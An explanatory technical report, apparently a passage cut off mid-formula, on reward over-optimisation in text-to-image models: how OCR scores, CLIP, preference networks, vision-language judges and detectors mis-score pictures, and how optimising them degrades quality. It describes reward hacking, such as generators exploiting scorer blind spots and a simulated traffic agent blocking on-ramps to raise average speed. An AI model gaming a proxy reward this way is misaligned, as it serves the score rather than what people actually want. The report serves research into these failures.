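# Reward over-optimisation in generative models: how optimising a learned human-feedback reward can degrade quality

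## What a learned reward is and what it means to over-optimise it

Developers often finish training a text-to-image model, which turns a written prompt into a picture, by adjusting it to raise a score that stands in for human judgement. They build a network or a rule to compute the score because they cannot ask a person about every picture that training produces. Reward over-optimisation happens when they push this training so far that the pictures get worse while the score keeps rising.

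In a clear case of over-optimisation, He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an openly available image generator, to put legible text in its pictures. The score came from optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads the letters in an image. Text accuracy rose from 0.58 out of 1 to 0.93 after 600 training steps. Meanwhile, the pictures' rating on HPSv3, a network trained to predict human preferences, fell from 9.70 to 8.11, an aesthetic score fell from 5.07 to 4.67, and a measure of variety within a group of pictures fell from 21.84 to 18.15. The sample pictures, which show storefronts with a word written on them, are noisy, with blurred backgrounds and visible artefacts.

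The score itself explains a good deal of this. He and colleagues took their prompts for the task from an earlier paper. There Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, had a language model write 20,000 training prompts, each asking for a sign with certain words on it, and scored every picture by this rule:

reward = max(1 − edit distance / number of characters requested, 0)

The edit distance is the smallest number of letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn the text in the picture into the text in the prompt. If the sign should read COFFEE and the software reads COFFE, the distance is 1 and the reward is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The formula doesn't include colour, lighting, sharpness or background, so training can ruin them without lowering the reward. Reading errors can also inflate the reward. *TextPecker* (2026) reports that text-reading software tends to restore the intended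 word from malformed letters and to skip distorted regions, which shrinks the edit distance.

Liu and colleagues had already seen the same pattern. When they trained without a penalty for moving away from the original model, accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.93, but DeQA, an automatic rating of image quality, fell from 4.07 to 3.66. With the penalty, accuracy reached 0.92 and DeQA stayed at 4.06. The two papers share several authors, so this is not a fully independent replication. All the measurements of damage also come from automatic scorers. Someone who needs a readable shop sign might well prefer a noisy picture with the right spelling, and we can't tell from these scores whether they would.

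OCR accuracy is a fixed rule, but the rewards this report mainly covers are networks trained on people's choices. These learned scores can go wrong in the same way, and understanding how requires knowing how the generator makes a picture and where the score comes from.

### From noise to a picture, one decision at a time

A diffusion model learns from spoiled pictures. Its developers take a training image, add random Gaussian noise in many small steps until only noise is left, and train a network to undo the steps. To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise, x_T, and works backwards. At each step the network takes in the current noisy image x_t, the prompt c and the step number t, and puts out the mean of a Gaussian distribution, from which the sampler draws a slightly cleaner image. After T such steps it arrives at x_0, the finished picture. (Stable Diffusion does all this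 on a compressed version of the image and decodes it at the end.)

Stable Diffusion 3.5 belongs to a newer family, the flow-matching models. Here the developers draw a straight line between a picture and a sample of noise,

x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · x_1,

where x_0 is the picture, x_1 is the noise and t runs from 0 to 1. The network learns the velocity along that line, x_1 − x_0, and generation follows the predicted velocity from the noise end back to the picture end, by default in 40 steps for the Medium model. Once the starting noise is fixed, so is the picture. Reinforcement learning, which improves a model by trying variations and favouring the ones that score well, has little to work with in such a process. Liu and colleagues therefore add fresh noise at every step during training and correct the velocity to match, in such a way that the overall distribution of images at each t stays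 what it was.

In May 2023, two independent papers, *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) and *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), recast the denoising procedure as a Markov decision process, which is reinforcement learning's model of a chain of decisions. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is the next, cleaner image. The policy, or the rule for choosing actions, is the network's Gaussian distribution over that next image. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it equals r(x_0, c), the score of the finished picture for its prompt. Since every other reward is zero, a policy that maximises the expected total reward also maximises the average score of the finished pictures.

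Most of these training methods need to know how likely the model was to produce a given output. For a finished picture, that would mean adding up every path of noise that could have led to it, which nobody can do exactly. Treating generation as a sequence of steps avoids this problem, because the probability of a single step is a Gaussian with a simple formula. Training can then raise the probability of each step on the paths that ended in a high score.

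*Flow-DPPO* (2026) still uses this formulation, as does a recent survey, *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026). The survey adds that rule-based checks or automated evaluators at the final step provide objective and stable training signals. The lettering case gives reason to doubt that such signals are enough, because the pictures became noisy even though edit distance is about as objective as a reward can be. Part of the trouble is that the generator is trained on one number for the whole picture, with no indication of which feature earned it. If noise happens to help the letters be recognised, training reinforces the noise.

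### From people's choices to a score

Most people find it easier to say which of two pictures they prefer than to give one a precise score. Developers of reward models therefore commonly show annotators several pictures for the same prompt and record their choices. They then train a network to give each picture a single score, so that the preferred pictures score higher. This network is often adapted from a vision-language model such as CLIP or BLIP, which takes both images and text as input.

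The usual bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It assumes that each picture has a score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring picture A to picture B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

With equal scores, the formula gives each picture a 50% chance of being chosen. The higher-scoring picture's chance rises to 73% with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2, and 98% with a gap of 4. To train the network, the developers compute the probability that the current scores give to each recorded choice, then adjust the network to reduce the negative logarithm of that probability, called the loss. Suppose A scores 1 higher than B. If the rater chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the rater chose B, the loss is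 1.31, and the adjustment brings the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

The predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so a reward of 9.70 is meaningful only relative to other rewards on the same scale.

The reward gap between two pictures measures how consistently raters prefer one to the other, and is a poor guide to how much better the preferred one is. If 95 raters in 100 notice a faint blemish and pick the other picture, the formula gives a gap of about 3. If raters split evenly over two wildly different styles, the gap is zero, however strongly each of them feels. A generator trained to widen the gap is optimising for agreement among raters, which usually, but not always, goes with quality.

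The most serious limitation is that the network also scores pictures quite different from those the annotators compared, and no human choices support these scores. The annotators saw pictures from ordinary generators and collections. He and colleagues point out that learned rewards in general are accurate only within the distribution of their training data.

Some learned rewards are fitted to ratings rather than paired comparisons. Black and colleagues used the LAION aesthetics predictor, a linear model on top of CLIP's representation of the image, which its makers fitted to 176,000 ratings from 1 to 10. Such predictors don't use the Bradley-Terry model, but they have the same weakness.

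### What makes a proxy hackable

The *proxy reward* is the score that training optimises, whether it comes from a reward model, a vision-language model or a rule such as the OCR formula. The *true objective* is what people want from the picture. Nobody can write it down, so developers can only sample it by asking people. The *reference model* is the generator before reward tuning.

The standard measure of the distance between the tuned model and the reference model is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(x) is the probability that the tuned model produces picture x, and p_ref(x) is the reference model's probability, then the KL divergence is the average of ln(p(x) / p_ref(x)) over pictures drawn from the tuned model, measured in nats. A tuned model that dropped half of the reference model's output and made each remaining picture twice as likely would have a KL divergence of ln 2, or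 about 0.69 nats. For diffusion models, the exact divergence is again hard to compute because the probability of a finished picture is unknown. Fan and colleagues proved that the sum of the divergences of the single steps is never less than the divergence of the finished pictures, and they used that sum instead.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of when a proxy can mislead. Most of the image literature uses "reward hacking" to mean over-optimisation. The paper calls a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if the proxy ranks some policy above another that the true reward ranks higher. One of its examples is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists. If it counts only the attic,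 cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would rather have the two clean rooms.

The definition is very demanding. Skalse and colleagues showed that when policies can involve chance, two rewards will always rank some pair of policies in opposite order unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. By that standard, practically every image reward is hackable. This gives a developer little to act on, and it leaves open whether training would ever reach the bad policy.

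Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed something closer to practice, and it is their version that research on images has borrowed. It has two parts. First, the proxy must be a reasonable one: over the behaviour of a starting policy, it must correlate positively with the true reward. Second, the proxy is hackable if optimising it fully can leave things worse than they were at the start. In the terms used here, with r for the proxy reward and R for the true objective:

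average R under p < average R under p_ref, for some p that maximises the average of r

One of their test cases was a traffic simulator, where average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. A policy trained on average speed learned to park its cars across the motorway on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. In all five environments they tested, the proxy correlated with the true reward at first, but unrestrained training then drove the true reward below its starting value. In the language-model case, they used a large reward model's score as the true reward and a smaller model's score as the proxy, and the large model's score fell from 16.37 to 9.16. They did not train on the large model directly because they found that it could also be hacked with enough optimisation.

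He and colleagues adopt the second part of this definition for image generators but leave out the correlation condition. Laidlaw and colleagues included that condition to exclude cases such as a proxy equal to minus the true reward. Optimising such a proxy lowers the true reward, but the proxy was never a good measure in the first place. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the condition when it restates the definition.

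The correlation also explains why over-optimisation begins with an improvement. Suppose training maximises the proxy r minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. He and colleagues restate the formula for the best possible result, which is the reference model with each picture's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and the whole rescaled. When β is large, the reweighting is slight, and the average of the true objective R changes by about Cov(r, R)/β, where the covariance is taken over the reference model's own pictures. If r and R correlate positively there, light optimisation makes the pictures better on average. As β shrinks, the tuned model moves towards pictures that the reference model hardly ever made, and the original covariance is no longer a good guide to their quality. If the reward was useless from the start, its covariance with R is zero or negative, and even light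 optimisation brings no gain or a loss.

Skalse and colleagues sketch the resulting curve, in which the true reward first rises with the proxy, then falls, sometimes quite suddenly, while the proxy keeps rising. The plots they cite come from reinforcement-learning agents, not image generators. The lettering figures given earlier compare only the start with step 600, so they show a fall but not where the peak was.

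Over-optimisation, as used here, starts at that peak, which comes before the threshold set by Laidlaw and colleagues. If the true quality of a model's pictures starts at 50, rises to 60 and then falls to 55 during training, the fall from 60 to 55 is over-optimisation, because quality dropped while the proxy kept rising. The model is still better than it was at the start, and the formal definition would apply only if quality fell below 50. A developer who finds the tuned model better than the original may still have lost half of the gain.

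The formula does not capture a loss of variety among outputs. Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore, a reward model built from paired human choices, without the KL penalty. The automatic quality scores rose, with the aesthetic score going from 5.39 to 6.15 and another preference score from 0.87 to 1.24. But the outputs settled into a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures. An average of per-picture scores cannot detect this, because a generator that returns the same excellent picture every time has an excellent average. Loss of variety counts as harm only if the true objective includes variety or if variety is measured separately.

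### Where the idea comes from

The worry predates these models. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The problem became serious in machine learning when researchers began training models on learned human preferences. Black and colleagues list examples of such training, from simulated robots in 2017 to summarisation in 2019 and 2020 and instruction-following language models in 2022. The summarisation researchers had already found that a language model optimised far enough against its reward model writes nonsense, and they introduced the KL penalty to limit this optimisation.

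Researchers applied the method to image generators in 2023. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on human feedback and used its scores to weight examples in supervised training, which improved colours, object counts and backgrounds. ImageReward, an open reward model trained on a large set of human assessments, appeared the same year, followed by the two reinforcement-learning papers in May. Fan and colleagues soon noted that the supervised approach often produced over-saturated or unphotographic images. They suggested that this might be because it trained on a fixed set of images generated by the original model. Their own method generates new images during training. They worried that the model would overfit to the reward and lose existing abilities, so they added the KL penalty from the language-model work.

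## How image reward models score a picture, and where they are wrong

Developers tune image generators against four main kinds of score. The first uses CLIP features to measure how well the picture matches the prompt or how attractive it is. The second comes from a network trained to predict people's choices, the third from a vision-language model that answers a question about the picture, and the fourth from fixed rules that check the output of an object detector or text-recognition system. Each kind ignores some aspects of the picture, and these can get worse during training without lowering the reward.

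### Scores that rest on CLIP

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. OpenAI trained them together on captioned pictures from the web, so that a picture and its own caption receive similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. The CLIP score of a generated picture is the cosine of the angle between its embedding v and the prompt's embedding w:

CLIP score = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

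A cosine can lie between −1 and 1, but in practice the scores are close together. *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) shows two pictures for the prompt "a book and a teddy bear". The one that people accepted as a match scored 0.324, and the one they rejected scored 0.352.

In this training, the networks learn to match pictures with captions, without any data on human preferences. Captions mostly name what is in the picture. *DRM* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that encoders of this type therefore keep information about what an image contains but lose much of the information about how it looks, including whether its structure is coherent.

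They also lose much of the information about how objects are arranged. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, tested this by comparing the scores for a right and a wrong caption of the same picture, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. CLIP was right 89.9% of the time when the wrong caption added an object or attribute that wasn't in the picture, but 48.9% of the time when the captions differed only in position, such as one object being above or below another.

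The aesthetic predictors described earlier use only CLIP's image encoder, not the prompt, so they don't lower the score of a beautiful picture for showing the wrong subject. If the image embedding omits a detail, such as the number of fingers on a hand, the predictor cannot recover it.

### Networks trained on people's choices

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used prompts from real users, with four to nine pictures for each. Trained annotators rated every picture for its match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the set from best to worst. A ranking of nine pictures yields up to 36 pairwise comparisons, and after two months the team had 136,892 comparisons over 8,878 prompts.

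ImageReward uses BLIP to extract features from the picture and the prompt, combines them through cross-attention (a layer in which one set of features draws on the other), and passes the result to a small network that outputs a single number. Xu and colleagues trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss. The model overfitted quickly, so they froze part of BLIP.

On 6,399 held-out comparisons, ImageReward matched the human choice 65.1% of the time. Two annotators agreed with each other 65.3% of the time, so the network predicted one person's choice about as well as another person would.

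The network may be less safe to optimise against than a panel of people. Annotators make different mistakes, which partly cancel when many of them vote, but the network makes the same mistake whenever the same feature appears. A generator can learn to produce that feature.

PickScore and HPSv2 are CLIP models retrained on people's choices between pictures, so each still scores a picture by the similarity between its embedding and the prompt's. PickScore's training data came from people using an image generator, while HPSv2's came from hired annotators, ten of whom judged each pair of pictures.

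HPSv3 (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaces CLIP with the vision-language model Qwen2-VL. For each picture, it outputs the mean μ and spread σ of a Gaussian distribution of possible scores. It predicts the chance that people prefer picture A to picture B by averaging the Bradley-Terry formula over scores drawn from the two pictures' distributions.

If the annotators' choices are inconsistent, the network can widen the spread instead of forcing the means apart. This raised accuracy on the team's own test set only slightly, from 76.3% to 76.9%. Changing the backbone mattered much more. When Ma and colleagues trained CLIP under the same conditions, it reached 63.5%, below the older HPSv2.

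The table below combines data sizes and preference accuracies from Ma and colleagues with the position test from Su and colleagues. The last row is a vision-language model without any preference training, which Su and colleagues scored using a method described later.

| Scorer | Built on | Human comparisons | Agrees with choices, ImageReward test set | Agrees with choices, HPSv3 test set | Picks the right position caption |
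|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | – | none | 57.1% | 48.6% | 48.9% |
| Aesthetic predictor | CLIP | none (ratings) | 57.4% | 59.9% | – |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 137,000 | 65.1% | 58.6% | 52.0% |
| PickScore | CLIP | 584,000 | 61.6% | 65.6% | 50.6% |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,000 | 65.7% | 65.3% | 50.0% |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.17 million | 66.8% | 76.9% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, asked a question | – | none | 56.6% | – | 97.0% |

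A preference model's accuracy depends a good deal on whose choices it predicts. PickScore was right on 70.5% of its own test set and 61.6% of ImageReward's. HPSv2 was right on 83.3% of its own test set and 63.8% of PickScore's.

People made the comparisons in HPSv3's training data, but an older scorer also influenced which images they saw. To include very high-quality examples, Ma and colleagues added 57,759 photographs from the internet, which they chose by keeping the top tenth of each category as scored by an aesthetic predictor.

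Image size is another limit. Ma and colleagues shrank their training images to 448 × 448 pixels, so a 1024 × 1024 picture loses about four-fifths of its pixels, and a malformed finger may no longer be visible. There is some evidence that such detail matters. When Zhang and colleagues raised the training image size from 256 to 512 pixels a side for a reward model built from a diffusion model, its accuracy improved on all four test sets.

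The most important weakness comes from the comparisons themselves. The two pictures in a pair usually differ in style, defects and content all at once, so a network can predict many choices from general attractiveness and hardly learn to check the prompt. Su and colleagues express this by splitting the score into two parts:

r(x, c) = a(x) + m(x, c)

Here a(x) is picture x's average score across all prompts, and m(x, c) is the remainder, which depends on how well the picture fits prompt c. Both pictures in a training pair have the same prompt, and the loss does not specify which of the two parts should explain the choice between them.

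HPSv3 judges positions much better than the CLIP-based models do, but in a counting test it was right on only 62.7% of captions, against 70.5% for Qwen2.5-VL. Su and colleagues conclude that preference training destroyed some of the underlying model's visual ability. The comparison is not conclusive, because Ma and colleagues say they built HPSv3 from the older Qwen2-VL. Su and colleagues also trained a small Qwen3 model on ImageReward's comparisons, which is a cleaner test and supports their conclusion. The model's visual reasoning fell well below its starting level, even when they changed only a small part of the weights.

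More votes alone don't remove the problem. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a preference model that learns from about 5 million votes covering more than 100 generators. The paper notes that such a reward does not explicitly check whether the picture follows the prompt, so it adds separate scores for requested content and for unwanted additions.

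### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Before each token it computes a probability for every candidate. A developer can therefore put a question to the model and use the probability of one particular answer as the score. Su and colleagues use this formula:

r(x, c) = P("Yes" | x, "Is this a good image of: c?")

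If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9, the reward is 0.9. This method needs no preference data, because the model learned to relate images and text in its general training. Other developers change the question or fine-tune the model to answer it. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) lists several scorers of this type, including DeQA, the quality rating used as a check in the lettering experiments, and ORM, a fine-tuned model that estimates whether the picture matches the prompt.

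This approach can be good at checking what a picture contains but poor at predicting which of two pictures people prefer. In the table above, Qwen2.5-VL picked the right position caption 97.0% of the time but agreed with people's choices between pictures only 56.6% of the time, about as often as CLIP.

The model's answer also depends on the question it is asked. If the question is whether the picture shows a wooden table and a fabric hat, the model may still confidently answer yes when the table is warped. Once the probability of a yes is close to 1, it can barely rise, so two pictures that both contain the right objects get almost the same score, however different they look. In Hong and colleagues' examples, ORM gave 1.0 to both a clean picture and a defective one for this prompt.

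### Object detectors and text readers

An object detector takes a picture and outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. It learns from pictures in which people have marked and named the objects. A rule then turns the detector's list into a reward. For the prompt "three deer", the rule can count the boxes labelled "deer", and for "a handbag left of a toaster", it can compare the positions of the two boxes. Hong and colleagues use Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts object names as ordinary text.

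The rule depends only on the detector's boxes, so a tennis racket with a bent frame, or one in an ugly picture, still counts as a racket if the detector recognises it. Text-recognition models have the same limitation, as the lettering case showed.

An advantage of these rules over learned preferences is that a developer can state exactly what they reward. But the detector they rely on is also a trained network and makes mistakes. If it draws two boxes around one deformed deer, a rule that counts boxes will count two deer.

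### The TIA2 benchmark

Kim and colleagues built the Text-Image Alignment Assessment benchmark (TIA2) to find out how well such scores separate pictures that match their prompt from pictures that don't. It has 550 prompts in three sets:

- 150 counting prompts, which ask for one to six of an object, for 25 kinds of object
- 300 composition prompts, one for every pair of those 25 kinds, such as "a cat and a dog"
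- 100 varied prompts from existing collections

For each prompt they generated 50 pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1, 27,500 in all. Three annotators labelled each picture good or bad according to whether it matched the prompt, and the majority decided the label. Only 41.6% of the pictures were labelled good.

Their main measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible threshold, this curve plots the share of good pictures that score above it against the share of bad pictures that do. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen good picture scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score that ranks every good picture above every bad one gives 1.

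On counting prompts, the AUROC was 0.595 for CLIP, 0.657 for ImageReward and 0.731 for PickScore. A typical counting prompt has about 22 good pictures and 28 bad ones, which makes 616 pairs of one good and one bad picture. With these AUROCs, CLIP would rank the bad picture above the good one in about 250 pairs, ImageReward in about 210 and PickScore in about 165.

The AUROC gives every pair the same weight, so it suits grading a whole collection better than it suits optimisation. Suppose two scorers each rank five good pictures and five bad ones. The first puts a bad picture at the top, the second puts a good picture at the bottom, and both order the rest perfectly. Each gets 5 of the 25 pairs wrong, so both have an AUROC of 0.80. But anyone who keeps only the highest-scoring picture gets a bad one from the first scorer and a good one from the second. Training has a similar effect, because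 it makes the generator produce more pictures like the ones that scored highest.

For this reason, Kim and colleagues also report average precision among the top-scored pictures. Average precision is usually calculated by taking, at each good picture in the ranking, the share of pictures up to and including that one that are good, then averaging those shares. AP@5 uses only the first five pictures.

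| Scorer | Counting: AUROC | Counting: AP@5 | Composition: AUROC | Composition: AP@5 | Varied: AUROC | Varied: AP@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.595 | 0.622 | 0.717 | 0.737 | 0.671 | 0.674 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.565 | 0.570 | 0.613 | 0.579 | 0.683 | 0.648 |
| ImageReward | 0.657 | 0.611 | 0.774 | 0.785 | 0.761 | 0.755 |
| PickScore | 0.731 | 0.711 | 0.785 | 0.848 | 0.747 | 0.779 |

The two measures sometimes rank the scorers differently. On counting prompts, ImageReward beats CLIP over the whole ranking but is slightly worse among the top five images. On the varied prompts, ImageReward has the highest AUROC, but PickScore does better among the top five. A developer who chose a reward by AUROC alone could therefore pick one that does worse on the top-scoring images, which optimisation favours most.

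PickScore looks like the best counter on TIA2, but that result may overstate how well it counts. In tests where Su and colleagues kept the picture fixed and changed only the number in the caption, PickScore was right 52.8% of the time on one counting test, which is close to guessing, and 73.8% on another, where CLIP reached 82.6%. The pictures in TIA2 differ in many ways besides the count. A picture with the wrong number of deer may also be messier, so some of PickScore's advantage may come from scoring messier pictures lower.

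TIA2 has two further limits. Its labels cover only the match with the prompt, so a picture of three hideous deer can count as good if the prompt asked for three deer. And every picture comes from an ordinary generator before any reward tuning, so the benchmark can't measure how the scores behave on the stranger pictures that tuning may produce.

### Clean pictures against defective ones

Hong and colleagues tested more directly whether the scorers recognise picture quality. They collected 202 pairs of pictures, each pair made from the same prompt, in which people had judged one picture free of visible defects and the other defective. They then checked which picture each scorer rated higher, counting a tie as half a correct answer. Accuracy was 53% for HPSv2 (which they shorten to HPS), 42% for the aesthetic score and 68% for ImageReward.

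| Scorer | Clean picture higher | Tie | Defective picture higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |

With 202 pairs, guessing would usually land within seven percentage points of 50%, so the results for HPS and DeQA are no better than chance. The aesthetic predictor's accuracy is far enough below 50% that it probably favours the defective pictures. The test doesn't show why. The pictures in a pair have the same prompt but may differ in colour, lighting and composition, and the predictor may be responding to those differences.

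The DeQA result also affects how to read the lettering experiment, where a stable DeQA score was part of the evidence that a KL penalty had protected the pictures. If DeQA barely responds to malformed objects, a stable score is only weak evidence that objects stayed well formed. It may still respond well to noise and blur, which were the visible problems in that experiment.

The detector, ORM and UnifiedReward (a vision-language model fine-tuned to score images) fail differently. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs, and favoured the clean one in 46 of the other 59. Its 58% therefore comes mostly from half-points for ties, and defects usually don't change its score.

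This test is small, and the team built it while developing its own remedy, a defect score called ArtifactReward. I would be wary of using it to rank scorers that are only a few points apart, but the differences between random choice, a tie and a reversed preference are large enough to take seriously.

### What the errors offer to an optimiser

If a reward model gives a picture the same score with or without a defect, training does not discourage the defect. For example, a generator might make a bird easier to detect by drawing it larger and simpler, and this might also tend to give it a second beak. A detector reward rises with the first change and does not fall with the second, so training favours both, even though the second beak does not itself raise the reward.

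It is worse when a reward prefers the defective picture, because training then pushes the generator towards the defect or features that accompany it. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks for a handbag to the left of a toaster. HPS scored the clean picture 0.227 and the defective one 0.290, while ORM scored them 0.60 and 1.0. Either reward would push a generator trained on those two pictures towards the defective one. When they trained a generator on HPS, the detector and ORM, malformed objects appeared under all three.

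A generator can exploit preference models in a different way, through a(x), the part of the score that doesn't depend on the prompt. If a certain style raises a(x), it raises the reward for every prompt, whereas improving m(x, c) means getting the objects, their number and their positions right each time. The style is therefore likely to be easier to learn.

*Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this explanation. Training the generator FLUX.1-dev on PickScore, without a KL penalty, raised its PickScore from 22.70 to 23.78 but lowered its score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects, colours, numbers and positions, from 62.2 to 58.8. Training on HPSv2 lowered the GenEval score to 58.4, and training on HPSv3 lowered it to 61.1. The aesthetic score rose in all three cases.

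A rare exploit can still matter. Suppose one picture in 100 has a flaw that earns it the top score. This would barely affect the reward model's measured accuracy on random pairs. But if someone generates 100 pictures and keeps the highest-scoring one, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the flaw, in which case they will keep a flawed picture.

A scorer can be excellent for comparing generators and still be risky as a reward. Ma and colleagues ranked 11 generators by their average HPSv3 score over thousands of pictures, and the ranking correlated at 0.94 with the human ranking. Averaging reduces the effect of many errors on single pictures, whereas optimisation favours pictures that the scorer wrongly rates highly.

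### Whether newer judges have closed the gap

Many recent reward models are vision-language judges that look at two pictures together, write out their reasoning and name a winner. Such a verdict is not yet a score for one picture. Wang and colleagues turn it into one by generating a group of G pictures for a prompt, comparing every pair, and giving each picture the share of the others that it beats:

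reward = wins / (G − 1)

They use groups of nine, which means 36 comparisons for every prompt where HPSv3 would need nine scores.

Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2) is a common test for these reward models, and its text-to-image part has 1,000 pairs. Wang and colleagues found that HPSv2 matched the human choice on 55.0% of these pairs, PickScore on 57.6% and HPSv3 on 58.5%. HPSv3's score is far below the 76.9% it reached on its own test set. Wang and colleagues' own reward model, UnifiedReward-Flex, reached 69.2% on MMRB2 with 8 billion parameters and 69.9% with 32 billion.

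General-purpose models score in the same range. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports 70.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, 64.1% for Qwen3-VL-32B and 59.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B. *RationalRewards* (2026) claims that an 8-billion-parameter judge can come close to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of these numbers come from teams promoting their own judges, and the test set-ups may differ.

The gap has narrowed, but the best of these judges still disagrees with people on about three pairs in ten. People will disagree among themselves on some of those pairs, and the best current models may do better than the ones in these papers. Progress looks smaller on an older test, GenAI-Bench, where Wang and colleagues' figures range only from 68.8% for HPSv2 to 74.8% for their largest judge. Flaws in the test may partly explain this, since *RubricRM* (2026) found mismatched images and wrong preference labels in it.

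A judge that compares two pictures may also change its answer depending on which comes first, a problem that doesn't arise when pictures are scored one at a time. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) guards against this by running each judge on its 365 test pairs in both orders and averaging the results. Doing the same in training would double the number of comparisons.

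Some evidence suggests that a better judge makes a better reward. When Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on UnifiedReward-Flex, its GenEval score rose from 62.2 to 69.6, whereas all three preference models had lowered it. This improves on the weakness that Su and colleagues describe, the failure to check the prompt.

There is less evidence on how well modern judges detect defects. The closest model to a modern judge in Hong and colleagues' test was UnifiedReward, from the same family as Wang and colleagues' model. It rarely scored the defective picture higher, but it gave both pictures the same score in 92 of the 202 pairs. A judge that reasons at length might detect more defects. Agreement with people on MMRB2 can't establish this, because a judge could do well there by checking content and style while still missing a malformed hand.

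## Why stronger selection on a flawed score eventually hurts

If a reward's errors are Gaussian noise, unrelated to anything in the picture, choosing higher-scoring pictures always improves quality, though quality improves less than the scores do. For quality to rise and then fall, the errors must be of a different kind, such as errors tied to particular kinds of picture or noise that is occasionally enormous.

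### Selecting on noise

Suppose each picture has a true value V, and the proxy reward is U = V + X, where X is random noise independent of V. If both are Gaussian, the average true value of the pictures that score u is

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this formula and shows that it also holds approximately for any small, bounded noise. The fraction at the end is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in value. When value and noise have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so a picture that scores 4 points above average has an expected value 2 points above average.

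Now suppose someone generates n pictures and keeps the one with the highest score. If value and noise both have mean 0 and variance 1, the best of 16 pictures has an average score of about 2.5 and an average true value of about 1.2. For the best of 256, these averages are about 4.0 and 2.0. As n grows, the score overstates the true value by more, but the average true value never falls. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this overstatement to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

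A similar effect appears in image generation. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to generate up to 32 pictures for each of 398 prompts specifying objects, numbers, colours and positions, then used different scorers to pick one. A picture counted as correct if both a vision-language model and an object detector accepted it. A single picture was correct for 41.2% of the prompts. Picking from 16 raised this to 46.5% with PickScore and to 58.8% with a vision-language model that answered one yes/no question per picture. A perfect picker would have reached 75.6%. With 32 pictures, the vision-language picker reached only 60.3%.

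The mistakes among the picked pictures were also harder to detect. After people labelled the pictures, Bhatnagar checked how often the vision-language judge, which comes from a different model family than the picker, had accepted the wrong ones. It had accepted 34.7% of the wrong pictures from best-of-16, compared with 18.8% of those from a generator tuned with reinforcement learning. Bhatnagar's explanation is that the picker had scored each best-of-16 picture above 15 others, so the wrong ones tend to be wrong in ways that such models miss.

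### Rare pictures with very high scores

For quality to fall, the top-scoring pictures must be worse on average than pictures with somewhat lower scores. A few pictures that the proxy badly overrates are enough to cause this, and the mathematics of the KL penalty shows how they can come to make up most of the output.

As mentioned earlier, the mean proxy reward r minus β times the KL divergence is highest for a reweighted version of the reference model. He and colleagues write this *tilted distribution* as

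p*(x) = p_ref(x) · e^(r(x)/β) / Z

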